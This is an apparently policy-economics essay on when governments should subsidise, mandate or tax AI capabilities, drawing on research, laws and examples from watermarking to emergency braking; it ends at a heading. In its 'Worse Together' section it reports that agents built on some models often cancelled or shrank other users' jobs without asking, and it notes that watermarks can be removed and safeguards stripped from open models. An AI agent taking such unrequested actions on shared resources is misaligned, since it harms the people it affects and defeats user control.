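A convenience feature is a capability that mainly benefits its user, such as drafting letters, summarising meetings, arranging a calendar or shopping online. Arguments for subsidising such features often start from the claim that people value them highly, and the evidence for that is strong.

### A large benefit to users

In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI tools gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. In his slides, Collis gets this figure by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month over 12 months. The main sellers earned roughly $7 billion from the tools in the United States in 2024, according to a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

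An average like the $98 comes from a survey. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each respondent a single random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The share of people who refuse each sum traces a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value. People who give up a tool also stop paying for it, so the smallest sum they would accept equals their surplus, which is the tool's value to them minus its price, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains.

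Later surveys estimated the total at $116 billion a year in mid-2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. All these totals are inexact because respondents were answering a hypothetical question. The 2024 figure is the least reliable, because $98 is also the average from the July 2025 survey, and a smaller survey in December 2024 found that half of users valued the tools at 52 cents a month or less.

None of this surplus is an externality, because it goes to the people who choose to use the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave externalities out of their estimate, giving addiction, changes in people's expertise and the pace of scientific discovery as examples.

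The average is also a poor guide to what a subsidy would achieve, because people value the tools so differently. In Collis's slides, 44% of users would give them up for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse $400. Suppose a premium subscription costs $20 a month to provide and sells for $20, and the government pays for everyone's. A user who values it at $100 already subscribed, so the subsidy only saves them $20. A user who values it at $8 now subscribes too, and society spends $20 to produce $8 of value.

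The case for a subsidy is stronger when the seller charges far more than the service costs, because some people then go without a tool that is worth more to them than it costs to provide. But a seller with that much power can also change its price in response to the subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes a leading developer that sells access to its model to a firm building on it. A small subsidy for the firm's use can benefit everyone, including consumers. Under other conditions, the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy, and the firm ends up paying more than before.

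### Research spillovers

Building a convenience feature such as a meeting summariser takes research, and research has spillovers. But the estimates of those spillovers are averages over all research, so they support a general research tax credit, which lets companies choose their own projects. Targeted support needs evidence of spillovers well above the average. It is doubtful that convenience features have spillovers that large, since much of the work on them aims to win customers from rivals with similar products.

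Singapore subsidizes both research and the purchase of AI. Companies there can deduct four times the cost of qualifying research from their taxable profits, up to a limit. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* (2026), the same deduction will apply to up to S$50,000 a year of spending on AI in the 2027 and 2028 tax years. At Singapore's 17% company tax rate, the deduction cuts a company's tax bill by 68 cents for each dollar it spends, compared with 17 cents for ordinary expenses. A profitable company therefore gains from buying AI software that brings in only 39 cents per dollar spent. For the purchase to be worth its full cost, other people would have to gain the remaining 61 cents, before counting the cost of raising the lost tax elsewhere.

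### Early adopters as teachers

A better argument for subsidising adoption is that early users teach others. Singapore also gives six months of free premium AI tools to people who take selected courses, "to encourage learning-by-doing". Workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) learned about uses of AI from colleagues, in casual conversations and weekly meetings. But when colleagues teach each other, their employer benefits and has reason to pay. Only the lessons that spread to friends or other companies count as an external benefit.

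A subsidy can also make early adopters less convincing. A café owner who sees five neighbours paying for an AI booking assistant learns that five people in the same trade think it is worth the money. If the government subsidised some of them and nobody knows which, the owner learns less. *Hidden Eligibility and the Credibility of Adoption* (Lukyanov and Zolotarev, 2026) shows that in such cases the best programme is either small enough that people still copy the adopters or so large that the government no longer relies on imitation. The government can do better by publicly identifying some of those who qualified, because the other adopters then become persuasive again.

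AI use may also reduce what people learn from each other. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that someone who works through a problem learns about their own situation and also adds a little to shared knowledge. An AI agent that gives good personal advice replaces that effort, so the user makes a better decision today but the community learns less. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, shared knowledge eventually disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen as people ask AI tools instead.

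*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back their effort, and that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption looks weak now that AI agents produce new mathematics. In an extension where AI does generate some knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues find that shared knowledge still collapses, but not completely. Both papers favour better ways of pooling what people learn. If a government wants early adopters' lessons to spread, it should probably pay for a public collection of tested uses before subscriptions.

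### Fairness is a separate reason to pay

The externality test counts a dollar of benefit equally, whoever receives it. An app that describes images aloud may let a blind person read their own mail, but the benefit goes to the user, so the test gives it no extra weight. The state may still have reason to pay for the app, just as governments buy wheelchairs for people who need them without claiming that strangers benefit.

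Suppose the app costs $20 a month and is worth $15 to a blind person with little money. If each dollar of public spending costs society an extra 30 cents, the full cost is $26. The subsidy is worthwhile if we value each dollar of benefit to that person at $1.73 or more, which many people would accept. Cash would give the person more choice, but few sighted people want such an app, so subsidizing it lets the government help the right people without checking everyone's circumstances.

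Fairness justifies helping particular people, but it is a weak argument for giving everyone the same product. Under a partnership OpenAI (2026) announced in May, every citizen of Malta who completes an AI course can get a year of paid ChatGPT, however rich they are. OpenAI compares AI to electricity. Governments often help poor households with electricity bills, but most people pay their own.

The best evidence for the fairness argument is a randomised experiment in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people, but a gap remained in a later exercise without AI, which suggests that the benefit lasts only while people have access. A year of free access would therefore do little for fairness unless people can afford to keep using AI afterwards.

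### Models as shared infrastructure

Advocates of public AI want governments to support the underlying models. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025) calls for AI systems with transparent governance, fair access to data and models, and a clear public purpose. In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) warn that Europe's reliance on a few foreign companies threatens its autonomy and democratic decision-making.

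Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, offer an economic version of this view. They call language models quasi-public goods because many people can use a model at once and others benefit too, although its owner can shut people out. Their Public Goods Index averages scores for spare capacity, openness and net external effects. Of the five models scored, Meta's open-weight Llama ranks first at 0.77, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen second at 0.63, and ChatGPT last at 0.38. They suggest giving public computing power or research tax credits to models that score above a threshold.

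The index is a poor guide to subsidies. It gives Qwen only 0.30 for spare capacity and Claude 0.98, although anyone can download Qwen and run a copy without slowing down other users. With a full capacity score, Qwen would rank first with 0.87. The score for external effects relies partly on download counts, but many people download a model for their own use. A threshold would also reward developers for being open already, which adds no new benefit.

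Two parts of the public AI argument fit the externality test, though neither is a reason to subsidise meeting summaries. First, when a developer publishes a model, other people can build on it without paying. The funder has to weigh this spillover against the harm from users who remove the model's safeguards. Second, when a hospital chooses the same foreign supplier as every other hospital, it ignores that its choice makes the whole country a little more dependent on that supplier. This could justify paying for a backup model that public services can switch to.

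### Convenience that costs other people

Convenience features can also harm people who don't use them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools became common, a carefully tailored application helped a worker about as much as cutting their price by $26. Afterwards, employers gave tailoring much less weight because anyone could produce a tailored application. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also reports that AI assistance makes cover letters less informative.

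Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, so gains to others offset most of the harm to good applicants. The net effect is small but negative, which makes it hard to justify paying people to use such tools.

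The cost of poor AI-written work inside companies, by contrast, is mostly private, because the employer pays for the lost hours and can set rules for its staff. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American employees in which 40% had received such work in the past month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece.

### "Worse Together"

AI agents could in theory reduce externalities by making the bargains Coase described much easier to strike. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make bargaining easier but also to cause congestion, since everyone's agent can send messages and make requests with almost no effort.

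Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well agents coordinate when their users want different things. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, each with a shared resource that could not satisfy everyone:

- Researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight.
- Programmers share the machines that test their code before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so somebody else has to move.
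- Friends share a food order, a restaurant booking or a trip.

In each setting, Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The table gives results for two Claude models, and its team results come from teams that could exchange messages. In the first two settings, the percentages are shares of the best achievable result. In the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked.

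| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one friend made a request, such as to eat early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

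The teams failed in different ways. With the research budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the friend's request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the request.

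These results may make separate agents look worse than they are in practice, because the experiment compares them with one agent that knows what everyone wants. Friends without agents forget each other's requests too, and the experiment does not show whether they would do better than separate agents. The scenarios were also designed to create conflict over something scarce.

Fairly simple changes closed much of the gap. Opus 5 clinic agents that were told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the single agent. For group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran without the rule.

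Who should pay for such fixes depends on who controls the shared resource. A clinic can set rules for every agent that uses its calendar, and a booking site can make agents read their messages, so neither needs a subsidy. The harm is harder to prevent where nobody is in charge or the owner doesn't mind. A ticket seller, for example, still sells every seat when agents like those in Korinek and Balwit's example buy them all up. Subsidising personal agents would add to this harm.

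### When a convenience feature would pass

A convenience feature can pass the test if it gives a specific benefit to people who don't use it. Suppose a patient's scheduling agent checks whether they still need an appointment and cancels it if they don't. Building and running this costs $2 per patient a year and saves each patient $1 worth of trouble. For every ten patients, it frees one appointment a year, worth $60 to whoever takes it, so other people gain $6 per patient. This makes p 0.5 and e 3. If 80% of the money pays for work that would not have happened otherwise, and λ is 0.3, society gains $1.70 for every dollar the government spends.

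A private clinic that charges for each visit would pay for the cancellation function itself, because an empty slot costs it money. A public clinic with a fixed budget and a long waiting list has less reason to, and the waiting patients cannot pool their money to buy it. In that case, the health service should fund the cancellation function and let any scheduling agent use it, without paying for the rest of the agent.

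A common set of rules for agents that share a resource could pass the test for a similar reason. Paliskara and colleagues note that no standard system for such agents exists yet. Every booking site and calendar could use one, but a company that wrote it would also help its competitors. Public money could pay for writing the rules and testing them, including with agents from different companies. Companies would still have to sell the agents to people who want them.

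## When should the state require a capability rather than pay for it?

Once a capability passes the externality test, a government still has to decide how to act on it. It can pay for the work, require it by law, tax companies for the risks they create, make them compensate the people they harm, or offer a prize for solving a stated problem.

| Instrument | Who pays | What officials need to know | Where it works badly |
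|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Taxpayers | What companies would do anyway | Work that companies already do |
| Mandate | Companies and their customers | The right level of safety | Companies with very different costs |
| Tax on risk | Companies and their customers | The expected harm | Harm that nobody can estimate |
| Liability | Whoever caused the harm | Little in advance, though courts must establish cause and damage | Harm too large to pay for or too hard to trace |
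| Prize | Taxpayers, if someone succeeds | How to recognise success | Routine upkeep |

Under a mandate, the government raises almost no money, so the cost of public funds nearly drops out of the test, and additional work passes whenever p + e − h is greater than 1. Companies that already do the work pay nothing extra. But officials have to enforce the mandate, and companies pass part of its cost on to customers, some of whom stop buying. Mistakes also matter more, because a company can turn down a badly designed subsidy but has to obey a badly designed mandate.

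### Best shots and weakest links

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives to economists' traditional assumption that everyone's contributions to a public good add up. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect tampering in AI models, another laboratory's weaker method adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Someone who wants help making a poison can try every chatbot and use whichever one answers, so the public's protection depends on the least careful provider.

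Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models actors who each weigh their own loss from a system failure against the cost of preventing it. Suppose, for example, that 100 companies rely on the same payment system and each would lose $9,000 if it failed. Spending x thousand dollars on safety work cuts the risk of failure to 1/(1 + x).

If the best method protects everyone, one company acting only in its own interest spends $2,000, which leaves a one-in-three risk, and the other 99 spend nothing. The group would do best with a single $29,000 effort, which would leave a risk of one in thirty and cut total expected losses and costs from $302,000 to $59,000. The government can achieve this by paying one good laboratory. Ordering all 100 companies to do the same research would cost $2.9 million without making anyone safer than the single effort would.

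Now suppose the system is only as safe as its least careful user. Every company then has to spend, so each improvement costs 100 times as much. The best level for the group is $2,000 each, which is also what each company would choose alone. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical actors. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule, and Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in experiments (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

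A weakest-link problem therefore needs a mandate only when the actors differ. Suppose the system has two users, a bank that would lose $441,000 and an online shop that would lose $9,000. The shop spends $2,000. The bank would like to spend $20,000, but spending more than the shop does would not reduce the risk, so it spends $2,000 too. The best level is $14,000 each, which cuts the risk from one in three to one in fifteen and saves $96,000 overall. The shop would be about $10,000 worse off, but the bank would gain about $106,000 and could pay the shop to comply. Thousands of users cannot negotiate such a deal, and the problem gets worse as more join, because the least careful member of a larger group is likely to be more careless.

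A law could require $14,000 of safety work from each user, or courts could treat that amount as due care. A shop that spent only $13,000 would then have to pay the bank's $441,000 loss if the system failed. With a one-in-fourteen risk of failure, saving that last $1,000 would cost the shop $31,500 on average. Varian finds that strict liability, which makes the injurer pay even if it was careful, does not work here in general. A party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and in a weakest-link system both parties have to be.

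New methods, specifications and test suites are mostly best-shot goods, so the state should pay for them. A prize is useful when officials can recognise a solution but can't tell who will find it, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, although contestants duplicate some of each other's work. Refusals are closer to the weakest-link case, which is why Moonshot's removal of hacking material achieved little while attackers could download a more capable model elsewhere. A mandate that binds only one country's providers has the same problem. If the weakest link is a small hospital that cannot afford the required work, the state may have to pay for it.

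### What liability cannot reach

Liability did better than a subsidy for companies that underspend on security, because it made them weigh outsiders' losses. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, adds that under liability the state never has to estimate the expected harm, since injurers pay for harm that occurs. He concludes that the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for cases where victims would not sue.

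Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their products better than officials do, and courts act only after something has gone wrong, so knowledge and running costs often favour liability. The other two factors can favour regulation, because someone who receives a fake invoice from a hijacked agent may never learn which agent sent it, and a small developer could cause far more damage than it can pay for.

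Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies injurers who cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make them liable for $30,000. To apply this to AI, suppose that a developer's model could cause an accident costing other people $1.6 billion. The chance is 1% without safety work, and spending x million dollars divides it by 1 + x. The best amount to spend is $3 million, which cuts the expected damage from $16 million to $4 million. What the developer actually spends depends on its assets and on the liability rule:

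| Developer's assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending if it is liable only when careless |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 million | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| $1.6 billion | $3 million | $3 million |

A due-care rule gives the middle company a stronger incentive to take care because meeting the standard frees it from all liability, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. Neither rule gives the smallest company enough incentive, because its expected loss is at most 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, much less than the $3 million cost of care.

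Companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the injurer would never have borne. The law could make insurance compulsory, but insurers would then need to be able to check how careful a company is, because otherwise being insured gives the company less reason to be careful. AI developers may also struggle to find cover, since major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

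### Prices or quantities

A tax or a subsidy sets a price and lets companies choose how much safety work to do. A mandate sets the quantity. With perfect information the two give the same result. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out in 1974 which is better when officials are unsure of the costs. The advantage of prices is approximately

σ² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

where σ² measures how uncertain officials are about the cost of the next unit, C″ is how fast that cost rises, and B″ is how fast the benefit of the next unit changes. B″ is usually negative, because later units do less good. Mandates are better when the benefit falls off faster than the cost rises.

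In the security test example, with amounts again in thousands of dollars, each further test was worth 1 less to the companies, so C″ is 1. Every test brought strangers the same benefit of 20, so B″ is 0. Suppose a test is equally likely to cost 50 or 70, which makes σ² 100. With a subsidy of 20, companies buy 70 tests if the cost is 50 and 50 tests if it is 70, which is the ideal number in each case. A legal requirement of 60 tests would be 10 too few or 10 too many, and would do worse than the subsidy by $50,000 on average.

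Now suppose that safety depends on reaching about 60 tests, so the 60th test is worth $20,000 to strangers and each further test is worth $4,000 less than the one before. The ideal numbers of tests become 62 and 58. The requirement of 60 is close to both, while the subsidy still produces 70 or 50, so the requirement is now better by $150,000.

Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offers a price and too few aircraft turn up, the result could be disastrous. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse resemble the rescue, because falling slightly short can lose most of the benefit. Prices seem better suited to routine security testing across many different companies, since a single price leads the companies with the lowest costs to do the most. This comparison leaves out the cost of public funds, which counts against a subsidy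 but not against a tax.

### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a government should do when nobody knows how harmful an AI system is and its developer is more optimistic than everyone else. In their model, the developer can release the system to everyone, or first try it on a limited number of people and then release or withdraw it. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but each additional user adds less to that chance.

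As an invented example, suppose a system is worth $30 to each of 10 million people, and the developer can charge them the full amount. There is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, in which case each person's use does $1,200 of damage to others. The expected damage is therefore $120 per user, which is too high to justify immediate release. A trial may still be worthwhile, because a system that proves harmless can then go to everyone. Suppose that a trial of 5 million users would certainly reveal whether the system is harmful, that a smaller trial of n users would do so with probability √(n/5 million), and that the period after the trial counts as much as the trial itself.

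The best trial then has 450,000 users. It costs society about $40 million on average and has a 30% chance of settling the question, which is worth about $81 million.

Suppose the state taxes the developer for all the damage the system does. If the developer shares society's 10% estimate of the chance of harm, it will choose the best trial. If it puts the chance at 5%, it expects to pay $60 per user and tries the system on about 4.5 million people, ten times too many. By society's estimate, this trial has an expected loss of about $150 million. If it puts the chance at 2%, it expects to pay $24 per user, less than the $30 it earns, and releases the system to everyone, at an expected loss of $630 million by society's estimate. The tax is set at the right amount in every case, but it does too little to restrain a developer who underestimates the chance of having to pay it.

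The state could instead charge developers for the expected damage in advance, using its own estimate. This corrects the final decision on release, but during the trial period an optimistic developer still overrates the chance of good news and tests on too many people. To correct that, the tax would have to depend on the developer's private beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

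Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator cap the size of the trial, at 450,000 users in the example, and decide on wider release from the results. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and wants to test on at least that many people, so the regulator can set the cap without knowing what any of them believes.

The advantage of this over charging in advance depends on the numbers. In the example, the developer who puts the risk at 5% would respond to an advance charge of $120 per user by running a trial of about 500,000 people. That is only slightly too many, and the loss to society is tiny. The big gain comes from acting, by either method, before the damage occurs.

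A cap on liability does similar damage even when the developer and society agree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues model the cap by limiting the developer's tax to what it earns from sales. In the example, the developer would then have a 10% chance of owing at most $30 per user. Its expected bill is $3 per user, so it releases the system to everyone. Charging in advance still produces the right final decision but not the right trial, while trial limits and approval still work.

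The recommendation rests on strong assumptions. The model uses society's estimate of the risk to evaluate every outcome, and the regulator shares that estimate. If the optimistic developer is right about the risk, the policy can block a good product, because the trial of 450,000 people reveals nothing 70% of the time and the regulator then refuses release. A real regulator could extend the trial, but the model has only two periods and doesn't allow this. The 2026 version also treats the system as fixed. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let developers choose how novel a system to build, and found that testing and approval could leave that choice inefficient.

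It must also be possible to withdraw a model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the regulator can only allow or forbid its release, although the developer could first run a trial on its own servers. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a precedent for limited release of models that stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, so a legal duty would matter most for developers who would not limit release voluntarily.

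### When a weak rule makes things worse

A mandate can reduce safety if it binds the wrong company in a supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The provider brings safety up to some level, and the specialist adds more. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

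In their simplest example, revenue equals the safety level and both cost factors are 1. If the companies split revenue equally and no rule applies, each raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each then earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The provider can stop investing, because the specialist must then reach 0.4 alone to sell anything. The provider earns 0.2 at no cost, more than before. The specialist's profit falls to 0.04, still enough to stay in business, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. If the law instead requires 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25, more than with no rule. Without the law, neither would have trusted the other to invest that much.

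Several assumptions produce the backfiring:

- The provider moves first, and its work replaces the specialist's one for one.
- The companies share revenue, and the specialist makes enough profit to absorb more of the work.
- Customers pay for safety, so the companies would provide some without a rule.
- The required level is lower than the level they would reach anyway.

Competition between providers, which the model leaves out, might also limit how much work a provider could shift onto its customers. Tsoy's travel agencies cut their own safety work when a subsidised provider did more, whereas here the provider cuts back because the law binds its client.

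The assumption that customers pay for safety is especially important for the externality test. When safety protects only strangers, companies provide little of it without a rule, so even a weak requirement is likely to increase it. The risk that a requirement will backfire is greatest for capabilities that mainly protect buyers, where the case for a mandate is already weak. Legislators can reduce this risk further by placing duties on both companies or by setting the requirement above current practice.

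### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose that they used AI. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

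California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026.

The people who gain are mostly strangers, such as voters who see a fake video of a candidate. The person who made the content often gains nothing and may prefer that nobody can tell, so p can be negative.

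OpenAI's text watermark shows how the risk of losing users to rivals holds companies back. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text for about a year but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI also said that running the text through another model easily removed the mark, and worried that it would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

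The users' objection depended on rivals not marking their text, which is a good reason for a rule. A company that marks its text alone loses customers, but a rule that covers every company removes that disadvantage. Marking also seems to do little harm to quality. Google found no noticeable loss when it tested its watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses.

The marks are much weaker in text than in images. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose words from one half. If 70% of the words in a marked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in ordinary writing, a 200-word text contains about 140 favoured words instead of the expected 100. That would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. A 20-word text contains 14 instead of 10, which happens by chance about once in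 17 texts. This method therefore cannot reliably mark short messages, and rewording a long one replaces the favoured words that the detector counts.

A determined forger can also use an open-weight model and switch off the marking, so marking is partly a weakest-link problem that no single jurisdiction can solve. Marking will still identify much ordinary content whose makers don't try to hide its origin. That is probably worth the small cost for images, audio and video, where one convincing fake can reach millions. For text the benefit is doubtful, and California's narrower law looks more sensible than Article 50. Both laws would work better with detectors that can read every provider's marks. A shared standard for these detectors is a best-shot good, and public money could pay for it.

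### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars is a more mature example. It uses cameras or radar to stop a car when the driver does not react. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required it in all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

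NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle, and would save at least 362 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year. The agency put the net benefit at $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion a year, depending on the discount rate. The rule would still break even if it cost 17 times as much, or about $400 per vehicle. Carmakers argued that the true cost would be far higher because many cars would need new hardware, and their trade association sued in January 2025.

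IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have now voluntarily fitted automatic braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. IIHS is a research body funded by insurers, which gain when cars crash less. Because carmakers were already fitting basic systems, a subsidy for them would have added very few. NHTSA allowed for this voluntary fitting by counting mainly the cost of better software and, for about 5% of vehicles, an extra radar.

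A mandate adds the most when buyers have little to gain from the capability themselves. Drivers benefit from a system that prevents a crash with the car in front, but pedestrians benefit from sensors that work better at night and have no say in the purchase. In 2022 IIHS found that automatic pedestrian braking cut pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall but made no clear difference on unlit roads at night. Few buyers test how well a car brakes in the dark before they choose it.

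In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031 (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The head of the agency said that the technology had progressed less than expected and that the agency wanted to set stricter requirements. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the change as a way to ensure a safe rollout. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, and odd given that the government is also speeding up the approval of self-driving cars that use automatic braking.

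By the 2024 estimates, each year's new cars would save about 360 lives if they met the standard, so the two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths over time. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems anyway. If they could not have met the standard by 2029, keeping the deadline would have cost more than the regulator estimated. A staged rule might have prevented many of these deaths by keeping the 2029 deadline for what good systems can already do and delaying only the hardest tests until 2031. Weitzman's framework also favors a staged rule, because NHTSA is much less certain about the cost of the hardest tests than about the cost of the rest.

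### Audits and disclosure

Three American states now require safety disclosure from large AI developers.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

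The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before they passed it.

Disclosure benefits people who never deal with the developer. Other companies learn which failures to look for, and courts can more easily establish who was careless, which makes liability more effective. Embarrassment and legal risk discourage disclosure, just as they discourage companies from reporting incidents, so requiring disclosure works better than paying for it.

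The cost should be small for the companies concerned. If a developer needed $3 million a year for staff to write frameworks and reports, and $2 million for an audit, the total would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold in New York, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The three laws also overlap, so a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's too. The larger problem may be that companies investigate less in order to have less to report.

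A capped fine weakens these duties. New York's law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. In Weitzman's terms, a requirement with a low maximum fine works like a price, because the company can choose to pay it. A developer that expects an honest report to cost it $50 million in lost sales might risk the fine if it thought nobody would find out. Whistleblower protection increases that risk and may deter more violations than the fine does.

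An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies and the auditor's freedom to report bad news. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor may win more business. Illinois could reduce the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors or by checking a sample of their work, as regulators do in financial auditing. Auditors also need agreed methods. Public money could pay for those before the first audits in 2028, while developers pay for the audits.

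The thresholds limit what any of these laws can do. They spare small companies a heavy burden, but a small developer can still build a dangerous model and is the least able to pay for the damage. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it will miss a capable model trained with fewer. A test for dangerous abilities would be a better trigger. A public institute could run it at no charge on models from developers below the threshold, and only developers whose models showed such abilities would then face the full duties.

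## What do governments fund now, and does it pass the test?

Several governments already pay to make AI safer, and much of that money goes to the kinds of work that pass the externality test. Judging a programme requires knowing its budget and what the money buys. It also requires knowing whether someone else would have paid for the work, which determines how much the funding adds (its additionality), and whether outsiders can use the results, which largely determines how much of the benefit reaches people who never paid.

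| Programme and what it buys | Sum | Would others have paid? | Are results open? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: independent tests, safety research | £240m, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Hardly | Partly | Passes |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab: detecting biological threats | £100m | No | Too early to tell | Probably passes |
| UK Sovereign AI: shares in British AI companies | £500m | Often | No | Mostly fails |
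| Alignment Project: research grants | £27m, partly private | For some topics | Probably | Passes |
| UK Safeguarded AI: tools for proving AI systems safe | £59m | For some of it | Probably | Passes in part |
| US AI Forge: university research | $0.75m to $3m per project | For some topics | No published rule | Passes if results are open |
| US standards centre: tests, voluntary standards | Up to $10m for 2026 | Hardly | Partly | Passes |
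| US Reliable AI Research Act: prizes | $10m over five years, not yet law | Partly | Not required | Passes if winners must publish |
| EU AI Office contracts: tests for enforcing the AI Act | About €9m | No | Partly | Passes |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre: safety research and testing | S$50m | Hardly | Largely | Passes |

### Britain's safety institute

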